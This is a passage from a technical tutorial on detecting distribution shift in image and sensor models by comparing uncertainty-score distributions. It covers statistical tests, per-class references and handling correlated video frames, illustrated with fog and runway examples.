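| Distance-aware network | 1 | Should rise | Should rise, even if the predictions remain good |
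| Evidential network | 1 | Should rise as evidence disappears | Rises only if the network finds less evidence |

Suppose the ensemble from the runway example receives two images taken from the same position, one in fog and one at dusk. Some of its training images had hidden markings, so in fog every member outputs a near-average estimate with a large variance. At dusk the lines are visible, but the members respond differently to the unfamiliar colours.

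| Conditions | Five predictions (m) | Average variance | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Dense fog | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Dusk | 0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 1.6, 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If images like these were typical, the density of the total variance would shift to the right by the same amount in fog and at dusk. The density of disagreement would shift right at dusk but slightly left in fog, so a monitor that flagged only higher disagreement would miss the fog. The density of the average variance would shift clearly in fog but only slightly at dusk.

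The formulas also affect the shape of the density. Entropy and evidential uncertainty have fixed maximum values, so very unfamiliar images cluster near the maximum. Ensemble variance has no maximum and can produce a long tail. It is also noisy when the ensemble has few members. If the predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, a variance computed from five of them would typically be off by about 70 percent, compared with 20 percent for 50. This noise widens the densities for both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, making them harder to tell apart.

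### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

If the table's split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were reliable, a monitor could tell fog from dusk by checking which part had grown. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part makes this seem possible. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or give 20 percent as a best guess from very little data.

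*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, argues that researchers use each of the two terms for several different quantities. One meaning of aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain after training on unlimited data. An ensemble or a dropout network computes its current estimate of the noise, averaged over its members. With limited data, this can be a very poor estimate of the uncertainty that would remain. The paper demonstrates this with models simple enough for exact calculation, and the error shrinks only as data accumulate. A network that was never trained on images of fog has no such data for fog, so the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is probably least reliable where a monitor would need it.

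The paper also rejects Kendall and Gal's claim that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. Kendall and Gal's own road-scene results had already cast doubt on this claim.

Uncertainty can be defined in terms of the decision someone has to make and the loss that follows from a wrong one. It is then the expected loss, under the model's predictions, of the best available action. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. An operator who only cares whether an estimate is within 1 metre of the truth would need a third measure, the smallest achievable probability of missing by more. Under this definition, how much of the uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the developers plan to collect.

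*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* challenges ensembles more directly. For classifiers, the usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy. Suppose it is equally likely that "left" is correct 90 percent of the time or that "right" is. If half the members predict "left" with 90 percent probability and half predict "right" with 90 percent probability, the average prediction is 50–50 with an entropy of 0.69, the average entropy is 0.33, and the disagreement is 0.37, which is the correct epistemic uncertainty. But the prediction that minimises the training loss is 50–50, so with enough training every member converges to it. In an experiment with eight small networks, measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 while the true value stayed at 0.37.

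That result applies to networks that train across many datasets. An ordinary ensemble trained on one dataset is closer to the paper's other case, a linear model with more weights than examples. Training such a model changes its weights only in the directions that the training inputs span, so the weights keep their random starting values in every other direction. The ensemble's disagreement on a new input is the variance of those starting values multiplied by the squared length of the part of the input that lies outside the span. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights therefore quadruples the disagreement, even though the training data are the same.

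This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the number as an amount of ignorance, but a less serious one for detecting shift. The part of the ignorance that the ensemble reveals grows as inputs become less like the training data, and the arbitrary scale is the same for the reference set and the deployment window if both use the same ensemble.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of evidential networks in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*. They proved that a wide class of these methods trains the network towards a fixed target with total evidence 1/λ, where λ is a setting the developer chooses. With three classes and λ = 0.1, the sum of the α values approaches 13 and u approaches 0.23. With λ = 0.01, u approaches 0.03. The target does not depend on the number of training images. In their experiments, accuracy rose as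 they added data, but the supposed epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are really detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, and can be useful as such. They recommend training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This requires more computation during training, but the final network still needs only one forward pass per input.

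Two replies from 2026 concede much of this. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, agree that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They reinterpret it as "distributional" uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the class probabilities for an input, excluding uncertainty about the network's weights. When they added increasing artificial snow or brightness to small photographs, the evidential score rose along with other measures of distributional uncertainty, while ensemble disagreement followed a different trend. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to users' clicks, still treats it as a useful heuristic and adds a penalty that discourages the network from becoming certain too early.

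A monitor can use such a heuristic, but its developers have to record a new reference set whenever they retrain with a different λ, because changing λ alone would move the density.

### Ensemble uncertainty from a single network

Several recent methods aim for the behaviour of an ensemble or a Gaussian process at the cost of one network. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, start from a theoretical result about very wide networks. Under certain conditions, the variance of an infinitely large ensemble has the same form as the Gaussian process variance in the runway experiment:

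variance = Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

Here X is the set of training inputs. Under the kernel Θ, two inputs are similar if they would push the network's weights in similar directions during training. Inverting the matrix Θ(X, X) is impractical for big datasets, but the subtracted term is also what a wide network would predict for x after training on the similarities between x and each training input. Zanger and colleagues therefore train one network, g, to predict such similarities for many inputs at once. For a new image x, the uncertainty is Θ(x, x) − g(x, x), which takes a single forward pass to compute.

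The new method was tested on four collections of small greyscale images, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing. Each method was trained on one collection at a time and scored on how often it gave an image from outside that collection a higher uncertainty than one from within it. Guessing would score 50 percent. Monte Carlo dropout scored 85.7 percent, an ensemble of 15 networks 94.0 percent and the new method 96.6 percent. Adding altered copies of the training images raised the new method's score to 98.2 percent.

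The derivation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and an input known in advance, and the practical version adds approximations. Telling digits from clothing is also much easier than telling noon from dusk on the same runway. The highest score, 98.6 percent, required unlabelled images from the unfamiliar collections during training. For a car, this would mean collecting images of fog beforehand, which shift detection is supposed to make unnecessary.

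*Uncertainty Estimation for Adaptable and Reliable Robotic Vision* (Kristoffersson Lind, 2026) combines softmax with a normalising flow, a network that estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. The combined score is meant to imitate a Gaussian process, and it worked well for choosing which images a classifier should decline to label when some were unfamiliar. A single score is convenient for a monitor that stores one density per environment, but it cannot show whether a rise came from an ambiguous image or an unfamiliar one.

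## Comparing two uncertainty distributions

The monitor compares two lists of uncertainty values, for example 500 from the reference set and 50 from the deployment window. Because each list is a random sample, the two differ a little even when the images were taken under the same conditions. Detecting shift therefore requires a measure of how far apart the lists are, and a rule for deciding when that distance is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

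Suppose the score is a standard deviation in metres, as in the runway experiment. Under clear skies the scores follow N(0.30, 0.05²), a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In fog they follow N(0.35, 0.05²). Real scores rarely have such simple distributions, but we can use these two to calculate each method's result.

### From stored values to a curve

A histogram is the quickest way to look at a list of values, but its shape depends on the width of the bins. Narrow bins produce spikes and gaps, while wide ones can hide a real difference. A common choice, the Freedman–Diaconis rule, sets the width to

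2 × IQR / n^(1/3)

where n is the number of values and IQR, the interquartile range, is the width of the middle half of them. In the clear-sky example this gives bins of 0.017 metres for 500 values and 0.037 metres for 50, so a histogram of the window would have only about six bars.

A kernel density estimate produces a smooth curve instead. It centres a small bell curve on every stored value and averages them:

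f(u) = (1/nh) Σ K((u − uᵢ)/h)

Here K is the standard bell curve and the uᵢ are the stored values. The bandwidth h is the standard deviation of each small curve and has the same role as the bin width in a histogram. A rule of thumb for bell-shaped data, 1.06 σ n^(−1/5), gives h = 0.015 for the reference set and h = 0.024 for the window.

Using a different bandwidth for each list creates a difference that is not in the data. Smoothing adds h² to the variance, so the window's curve would have a standard deviation of about 0.056 and the reference curve 0.052, even if both lists came from images taken under the same clear sky. Someone comparing the curves by eye could mistake this for a small shift. Using one bandwidth for both curves avoids the problem, but too large a bandwidth hides much of the real difference. At h = 0.10, the overlap between the clear and foggy curves grows from 62 to 82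 percent.

Kernel estimates are also inaccurate near zero. Uncertainty can't be negative, but the small bell curves extend below zero. With a bandwidth of 0.02, a stored value of 0.01 puts 31 percent of its curve there. The estimated density right at zero is then only about half the true one. This doesn't affect the runway example, because its mean is six standard deviations above zero, but it matters for a confident classifier, which may give most images an entropy close to zero. A simple correction reflects the part below zero back across it, using f(u) + f(−u) for positive u. The same error occurs at the maximum possible entropy.

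The cumulative distribution avoids both problems. F(u) is the share of the n stored values that are at most u, so it rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/n and needs no bandwidth. A density is easier to read, but the cumulative distribution is usually the better starting point for a statistical test.

### Three measures of distance

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves:

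D = max over u of |F_ref(u) − F_win(u)|

For clear sky and fog, the gap is largest at 0.325 metres, halfway between the means. About 69 percent of clear-sky values and 31 percent of foggy ones lie below that point, so D is 0.38. The gap shrinks towards the ends because both curves start at 0 and end at 1. At 0.40 metres it is 0.14.

This makes the KS distance sensitive to changes near the middle of the distribution and insensitive to rare extreme values. If 5 percent of the window's values jumped from around 0.30 to 3 metres and the rest stayed the same, D would be only about 0.05. Replacing every standard deviation with its square or its logarithm would not change the distance, because it depends only on the order of the values.

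The Wasserstein distance is the area between the cumulative curves:

W = ∫ |F_ref(u) − F_win(u)| du

The Wasserstein distance W equals the average distance values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the fog example, every value moves by 0.05 metres, so W is 0.05. In the example where 5 percent of values jumped to 3 metres, W is about 0.05 × 2.7 = 0.135, almost three times as large. A developer who cares about a few very uncertain images may prefer this measure, but one who expects occasional glitches may not.

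The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the densities:

KL = ∫ p_win(u) log [p_win(u) / p_ref(u)] du

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the squared difference between the means divided by 2σ², which here is 0.5 nats. The logarithm gives a large weight to values that are rare in the reference set. For instance, a score of 0.45 metres is 12 times as likely in fog as in clear air.

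If the reference density is zero anywhere the window has values, the divergence is infinite. This happens easily with histograms. In the earlier table of 100 clear and 100 foggy images, six foggy images and no clear ones had an uncertainty between 2.5 and 3.0 degrees, so the divergence of fog from clear is infinite. The divergence of clear from fog, which puts the clear values on top of the fraction, is 0.83. Adding a small count to every bin makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the count added.

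| Measure | Clear sky against fog | Needs a density estimate | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS distance | 0.38 | no | changes near the middle |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.05 m | no | how far values move |
| KL divergence | 0.5 nats | yes | values that are rare in the reference set |

### Critical values and permutation tests

For the KS distance, statisticians have worked out how large D gets by chance when both lists contain independent values from one distribution. With n reference values and m window values, D exceeds

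1.358 √((n + m) / (nm))

about 5 percent of the time. For 500 and 50 values this critical value is 0.20. The smaller list matters most. An unlimited reference set would lower the critical value only to 0.19, whereas a window of 200 would lower it to 0.11.

The formula is an approximation and can be inaccurate for small samples, but software can calculate exact probabilities for these instead. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares implementations of the same test in different software libraries, because the implementation may affect how well the test detects shifts and how fast it runs.

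A permutation test works for any measure of distance, including the other two:

1. Calculate the distance between the reference set and the window.
2. Pool all 550 values, shuffle them, and call 50 of them the window.
3. Calculate the distance again, and repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
4. Count how many shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one. Add one to this count and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value, and a value of 0.05 or less counts as a shift at the 5 percent level.

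If a reference set contains the values 0.27, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.33 and a window contains 0.36 and 0.38, there are 15 ways to choose two of the six values, and only the actual window has a mean as high as 0.37. The p-value for a rise in the mean is therefore 1/15, or 0.067. No other arrangement can give a lower p-value, so a test at the 5 percent level could never raise an alarm with samples this small.

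*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies a permutation test to the distribution of an uncertainty measure on small pictures of clothing. The experiment adds noise with a gradually increasing mean to the pictures and repeats the test 100 times. The share of tests that detect a difference rises with the size of the shift.

The KS formula and the shuffling both assume independent values. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption, which causes false alarms, and repeating the test on each new window causes more.

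### A threshold and a group test on the same fog

The rule from the runway experiment sets the threshold at the mean of the clear values plus two standard deviations, which here is 0.40 metres. A monitor that applies this threshold to single images flags 2.3 percent of clear images and only 15.9 percent of foggy ones. To catch 95 percent of foggy images, the threshold would have to fall to 0.27 metres, which would also flag 74 percent of clear images.

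The KS test has no such difficulty with 50 independent images. The true gap of 0.38 is well above the critical value of 0.20, so the test would detect more than 99 percent of foggy windows with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent.

Most of this improvement comes from using 50 images at once. A monitor could keep the threshold at 0.40 and raise the alarm when at least four of the 50 images exceed it. That would happen in about 97 percent of foggy windows and 3 percent of clear ones. Counting works well here because fog shifts the whole distribution, including its upper end.

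With ten images, the critical value of the KS test rises to about 0.43, which is larger than the true gap, so the test would miss many foggy windows. A t-test, which compares only the two means, would still detect about 88 percent of them. The KS test is weaker here because it tests for any difference between the distributions. It does better when fog changes the shape of the distribution but not its mean.

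Experiments on real images also show that the uncertainty of a single image reveals little about a mild shift. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports results for seven methods that try to tell corrupted photographs from clean ones using each image's uncertainty. On a scale where 100 is perfect, they scored 55 to 59 for the mildest corruption and 70 to 80 for the strongest.

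### What a difference in uncertainty proves

If two uncertainty distributions differ, the images must have come from different distributions too. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let g be the whole calculation that turns an image into an uncertainty score. It is fixed once training is over.
2. Choose any range of scores, such as 0.35 to 0.40 metres. A score falls in this range exactly when the image belongs to a particular set, namely all the images that g turns into such a score.
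3. If the reference set and the window come from the same distribution of images, this set has the same probability in both. The range of scores therefore has the same probability in both as well.
4. This is true of every range, so identical image distributions always give identical uncertainty distributions. If the uncertainty distributions differ, the image distributions cannot be identical.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the difference between the image distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. Every set of scores corresponds to a set of images, but many sets of images do not correspond to any set of scores. The distance between the image distributions is therefore at least as large as the distance between the score distributions. For clear sky and fog, the total variation distance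 between the score distributions is 0.38, so the distance between the image distributions is at least 0.38.

Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality. It also holds for the KL divergence but not in general for the Wasserstein distance, since multiplying every score by ten makes that distance ten times as large.

The proof requires g to be the same for both lists. Monte Carlo dropout adds randomness to the calculation, which is harmless as long as the monitor samples in the same way each time. If an engineer reduced the number of passes from 50 to 5 after recording the reference set, the density would widen even if the images had not changed. The proof also applies to the true distributions, while a test uses only samples from them, so false alarms are still possible.

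Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, apply the same argument to a model's predictions. In their example, a fixed model that classifies chest X-rays predicts pneumonia in about 0.1 percent of patients for months, then in 5 percent in January. Because the model is fixed, the X-rays must have changed. Testing a model's outputs in this way is called black-box shift detection.

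The converse is false, because different images can give the same uncertainty distribution. Suppose a road has two kinds of scene:

| Scene | Share of images | Uncertainty in clear air | Uncertainty in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 50% | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Tunnel entrance | 50% | 0.40 m | 0.20 m |

In both conditions, half the scores are 0.20 and half are 0.40. Every image and every score has changed, but no test on the distribution of scores could detect the change, however large the window.

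Lipton and colleagues prove that the converse holds under label shift, where only the shares of the classes change. The distribution of a classifier's predictions depends on those shares through its confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for each true class. If this matrix is invertible, only one set of shares can produce a given distribution of predictions, so the shares cannot have changed if that distribution has not. The result does not apply to fog, which changes how each class looks.

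The gap's practical importance is a matter of judgement. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) agree that shifts which leave the reduced data unchanged are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are exceedingly unlikely unless someone creates them on purpose. They mostly reduced each image to 10 or 32 numbers. A single uncertainty score discards much more information, so their optimism is harder to justify in that case.

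### How such tests performed on image classifiers

Rabanser and colleagues tested shift detectors on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They created shifts by adding noise, rotating and enlarging images, and removing examples of one class, and they varied the share of images affected. The method that worked best overall ran a KS test on each of the ten softmax probabilities of an ordinary classifier. It reported a shift if any of the ten p-values fell below 0.05/10, a Bonferroni correction that keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5 percent.

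Across all the shifts, this method detected 47 percent from 50 images and 70 percent from 1,000. The same tests on raw pixels detected 26 and 54 percent. With softmax probabilities, the detection rate for strong shifts was 54 percent at 20 images, while weak shifts took 10,000 images to reach the same rate. With 1,000 images, the detection rate fell from 84 percent when the shift affected every image to 54 percent when it affected one in ten.

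These tests used ten numbers per image, whereas an uncertainty monitor uses one. Entropy is calculated from the ten probabilities, so by the data-processing inequality, a shift cannot change the distribution of entropy more than it changes the distribution of the probabilities. But a single test needs no Bonferroni correction, and whether that outweighs any loss of information depends on the shift.

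The study also found statistically clear shifts that did no harm. When a classifier trained on objects photographed from one side was given pictures from the other side, the test detected the change, but accuracy did not suffer. Even the standard split of the digit collection into training and test sets contained a shift. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which makes no practical difference to a classifier, but a test with enough images will detect differences that small.

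*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced this work's tests on raw pixels and on random projections of them, but not the softmax method. The reproduced detection rates differed from the originals by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points. One of the largest differences, 14 points, came from KS tests on ten images, where D can take only a few distinct values.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) used entropy in a way closer to the method described here. It took 49,000 ImageNet photographs as a reference set and chose ten entropy thresholds, each with a different share of the reference images below it. For each new window of images, the detector checks whether too few fall below each threshold and averages the shortfalls. This amounts to comparing the two cumulative curves at ten points, but it detects only a rise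 in uncertainty, not a fall.

Performance is the probability that a shifted window gets a higher score than an unshifted one, so guessing would score 50 percent. With windows of 50 images and three networks, the entropy detector scored 94 to 95 percent. KS tests on the softmax probabilities scored 82 to 89 percent, and a t-test on the mean entropy scored 74 to 85 percent.

The t-test performed close to chance on photographs of things outside the network's classes, even with 500 images, whereas the ten-threshold comparison of the same entropies reached 99 percent with 50. One window of 1,000 such photographs had about the usual number of very uncertain images but far fewer confident ones than usual. The largest shortfall was near the threshold that about 40 percent of reference images meet. A monitor that checked only for extreme uncertainty would have missed this shift.

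The entropy detector was also faster. With a simulated reference set of a million images, it took about half a millisecond per window, compared with 95 seconds for the KS tests. However, the KS tests covered 1,000 softmax probabilities per image. A KS test on one stored score would take a small fraction of that time, and the reference values need sorting only once.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a more elaborate test designed for very small windows. It trains up to five extra classifiers to agree with the original one on the training data and disagree with it on the window. As in an ordinary ensemble, the classifiers disagree more easily on unfamiliar images. The Detectron then averages all the classifiers' predictions for each image, calculates the entropy of the average, and uses a KS test to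 compare these entropies with those from an unshifted group treated the same way.

The usual KS critical value does not apply because the classifiers were trained on the images they score. Ginsberg and colleagues instead ran the procedure on many unshifted groups and set the alarm level so that 5 percent of those groups would exceed it. The table shows the share of shifted windows each method detected at that level, for subtly different photographs of the same kinds of object and for tissue slides from other hospitals.

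| Method | Photographs, 10 images | Photographs, 50 images | Slides, 10 images | Slides, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron with entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Softmax probabilities | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |

The ordinary ensemble is the closest to a practical vehicle monitor. It did reasonably well with 50 images, but with ten slides it detected shift little more often than the 5 percent expected from false alarms. The Detectron does much better with ten slides, but it has to train new networks for every window. That is feasible for a hospital that checks its data once a week, but hardly feasible for a moving car.

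The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test. Dadalto and colleagues applied one KS test to 14 different confidence scores, using the same 1,000 reference images and windows of three images for each score. The shifted images were cartoons, paintings, origami and other renderings of familiar objects. Depending on the score, the probability of ranking a shifted window above an unshifted one ranged from 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 92 percent. Combining all 14 scores raised it to 94 percent. When the shifted windows contained eight images, all of unfamiliar objects, the combined score separated them perfectly from unshifted windows. However, an unfamiliar object or a drawing of a dog is a far greater change than light fog.

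### A separate reference for each predicted class

All of these comparisons pool the reference images, whatever the model predicted for them. In *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection*, Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) kept a separate reference for each predicted class. Their system recognises twelve activities, such as walking, sitting and clapping, from the way a person's body disturbs Wi-Fi signals rather than from camera images. An evidential network predicts the activity and outputs an uncertainty, which the system compares only with the uncertainties of training samples for which the network predicted the same activity.

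Let F_k(u) be the share of reference values for predicted class k that are at most u, and n_k the number of those values. The anomaly score is

A = −log max(2 min(F_k(u), 1 − F_k(u)), 1/(n_k + 1))

A value at the median gives a score of 0. A value higher or lower than 97.5 percent of the reference gives −log 0.05, or 3.0. The score is two-sided because a change in conditions can also make a network unusually confident. The term 1/(n_k + 1) keeps the score finite when u lies outside the reference range.

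Cotti and colleagues trained the network on recordings of one person in one room with the receiver in one position. They then tested it on eleven other datasets, for which they had moved the receiver, replaced the person, repeated the recording a few hours later or changed rooms. They used none of these data to choose the model or set the alarm level. The average probability that a shifted sample had a higher score than an unshifted one (the AUC) was 0.897. At a setting that rejected 5.2 percent of unshifted samples, the system detected 82.5 percent of shifted ones. With softmax entropy in place of evidential uncertainty, the average AUC was 0.662 and the detection rate 22.5 percent.

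The results varied by receiver position. When a different person took part, the AUC was 0.970 and 0.974 at two positions but only 0.693 at the third. In the other room, it ranged from 0.672 to 0.972. The same physical change can be easy to detect from one position and hard to detect from another, and there is no reason to expect cameras at different mounting points to be more consistent.

Softmax entropy had an AUC of 0.327 at one new receiver position, which is worse than guessing. The shifted samples had scores closer to the middle of the reference distribution than ordinary samples did. No threshold for unusual values can detect that, but a two-sample test could, because a distribution concentrated around the median differs from the reference.

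The experiment provides limited evidence about false alarms for two reasons. The unshifted test samples came from the same recordings as the training data, and Cotti and colleagues counted data from the same person in the same room a few hours later as shifted. A user would probably call the latter normal use, which would make some of the detections false alarms. They also left measuring the accuracy of the activity predictions after a shift for future work, so it is unclear whether the detected shifts were harmful.

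They point out that a pooled reference can hide a shift that is clear within one predicted class, though they did not run the pooled version for comparison. For example, suppose a driving network classifies each image as straight road or bend, and its reference set contains 500 of each. In clear air, its uncertainty follows N(0.20, 0.02²) on straight road and N(0.40, 0.05²) on bends. Haze then raises the uncertainty of one straight-road image to 0.30. Against the straight-road reference, this is five standard deviations above the mean, and the anomaly score reaches its maximum of 6.2. Against the pooled reference, the score is near zero, because almost all the straight-road values lie below 0.30 and almost all the bend values lie above it, which puts the hazy image in the middle.

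Pooling also weakens group tests. Suppose bends make up 10 percent of the images, and fog shifts only their uncertainty, from N(0.30, 0.05²) to N(0.35, 0.05²). The KS distance is 0.38 among bends but only 0.038 in the pooled distribution. Even with an unlimited reference set, the critical value falls to 0.038 only when the window contains about 1,260 images. Separate KS tests for bends and straight road, each at the 2.5 percent level to allow for running two, require only about 15 bends, or a window of about 150 images.

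A pooled reference can also cause unnecessary alarms. On a mountain road with many bends, the pooled distribution shifts towards the values typical of bends even if visibility is perfect. Separate references remove this effect as long as the uncertainty within each group stays the same.

Grouping by predicted class leaves fewer reference values in each group, and rare classes may have too few for a reliable comparison. It also relies on the model's prediction, so if fog causes the network to misclassify an image, that image is compared with the wrong group. A network that outputs a steering angle has no classes, but its developers could group images by ranges of the predicted angle. For a taxiing aircraft, developers could group images by position along the runway.

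## Monitoring a video stream

Consecutive frames from a moving car are nearly identical, and the monitor has to repeat its test every few seconds throughout the drive. Unless the developers account for both, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent may raise an alarm on almost every clear drive.

### Effective sample size

The lag-1 correlation, r, is the correlation between the uncertainty of one frame and that of the next. The simplest model of such data is a first-order process, in which each value's deviation from the mean is r times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. The correlation between frames k steps apart is then r^k.

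Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, studied this problem in climate records. For a long first-order process, n values determine the mean about as precisely as

n (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent values would. This number is the effective sample size. It follows from adding up the correlations at all distances, which multiply the variance of the mean by 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …), or (1 + r)/(1 − r).

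| Correlation between neighbouring frames | Frames equivalent to 50 independent values | Time at 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.7 seconds |
| 0.5 | 150 | 5 seconds |
| 0.9 | 950 | 32 seconds |
| 0.99 | 9,950 | 5.5 minutes |

If the uncertainty values of consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9, a window of 50 frames is equivalent to fewer than three independent values. A faster camera hardly helps, because its frames are closer together in time and therefore more alike. On a long straight road in steady light, values one second apart might still have a correlation of 0.9, and collecting the equivalent of 50 independent values would then take about 16 minutes at any frame rate.

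Other kinds of data can lose much less. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the entropies of successive tokens in a language model's output, where a correlation of 0.061 leaves 89 percent of the sample.

The formula applies to means, and Zwiers and von Storch warn that the effective sample size changes with the statistic, so the formula is only a rough guide for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. In *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, Lanzante (2021) applied the KS test to artificial first-order data. At high correlations, the ordinary test at the 5 percent level produced false positives about 30 to 50 percent of the time. Using the effective sample size made the test too cautious, with errors of about 5 to 10 percent, nearly all of them missed differences.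 Lanzante instead simulated many pairs of series with the same distribution and took the critical value from those, which works only if a first-order process describes the data well.

In practice r is also unknown. Zwiers and von Storch found that when they estimated the effective sample size from the data, their test of the mean gave too many false alarms unless the true effective size was above about 30. It is therefore hard to correct the test reliably when the window is short.

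### Thinning and resampling in blocks

Thinning means keeping only frames that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. If values from consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9, 950 frames carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. Keeping every 30th frame leaves 32 values, equivalent to about 29 independent ones. Keeping every tenth leaves 95 values, equivalent to about 46, so little evidence is lost, but neighboring values still have a correlation of 0.35 and the test needs a correction. Keeping every tenth frame also reduces computation, since a five-network ensemble used only for monitoring would have to run three times a second instead of 30.

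Permutation tests on video need to shuffle blocks of consecutive frames instead of single frames, to keep the runs of similar values that real windows contain. Shuffling single frames breaks up these runs, so the shuffled windows differ less from the reference set than real clear windows do. The blocks must be much longer than the time over which frames stay correlated, and there must be enough of them. If the deployment window is a single block, the p-value can't fall below 1/(k + 1) with k reference blocks, so a test at the 5 percent level needs at least 19 reference blocks.

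*Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) examines a related method that resamples blocks of a time series to test whether it follows a given type of distribution. In its simulations, 100 or 200 values seemed adequate when Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was no more than 0.25 between neighbouring values. For a first-order process with normally distributed values, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a tau of 0.71, far above 0.25. Keeping every tenth frame would lower tau to about 0.23, but collecting 100 values would then take 33 seconds.

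### Sliding windows and repeated tests

A sliding-window monitor compares the latest frames with the reference set, moves the window forward and tests again. With a 32-second window and no overlap, it runs about 112 tests an hour. If each test has a false alarm rate of exactly 5 percent, the monitor will raise five or six false alarms an hour on average in clear weather. Overlapping windows allow faster detection, but they add more tests and so more opportunities for false alarms.

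A Bonferroni correction for one hour of monitoring divides the 5 percent significance level by 112, the number of tests. With 500 reference values and a window with an effective sample size of 50, this raises the critical KS distance from 0.20 to 0.30. The true distance in the earlier fog example is 0.38, so the monitor can still detect the fog, but it takes longer. As foggy frames fill the window, the distance grows in proportion to their share. On average it reaches 0.20 after about 17 seconds and 0.30 after about 25. The correction also requires a fixed number of tests, which isn't available for a car in continuous use.

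A shorter window of frames fills faster but contains less evidence, so it suits sudden, large shifts. A longer window can detect mild haze, but it responds too late if the haze thickens quickly.

A window monitor can also compare averages instead of whole distributions. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean entropy of a reference window from that of the recent window. It combines this difference with a measure of change in the network's internal features and, when labels arrive, a measure of how far the network's confidence has drifted from its accuracy. The system uses these three signals to estimate the probabilities of no shift, covariate shift, concept shift and a shift confined to a subgroup.

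In their tests, a version that only raised alarms took 22 steps to detect a change of hospital in a stream of tissue images, and 28 steps to detect a change of style, such as from paintings to sketches. They didn't test entropy alone, so its contribution to these results is unknown. An average can also miss a change in the distribution's shape, as it did in Bar-Shalom and colleagues' tests.

Their system's statistical guarantee covers the model's error rate and is based on labels for randomly chosen recent inputs. The entropy signal only helps decide how many labels to request, and it has no guaranteed false alarm rate.

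### Setting the alarm level on whole drives

Developers can deal with correlation and repeated testing together by calibrating the monitor on complete drives that they held out from training:

1. Run the monitor over each clear drive, testing as often as it will in use.
2. Record the highest value that the test statistic reaches during each drive.
3. With 99 drives, set the alarm level at the fifth-highest of these maxima.

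If a new clear drive is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its maximum has a 5 percent chance of being among the five highest. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5 percent per drive, however many tests the monitor runs and however similar the frames are, so no formula for the correlation between frames is needed.

A 5 percent false-alarm rate requires at least 19 held-out drives, and a 1 percent rate requires at least 99, even if each drive contains 50,000 frames. The new drive must also resemble the held-out ones in its mix of roads and in its length, because a longer drive has more chances to reach a high value.

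### A foggy drive on a new road

Suppose all the reference drives took place on familiar roads in clear weather, and the model's uncertainty rises when the car enters fog on a new road. The cause may be the fog, or it may be the road's worn markings, unusual trees or sharper bends. Weather and route are confounded, so more frames from this drive cannot separate their effects.

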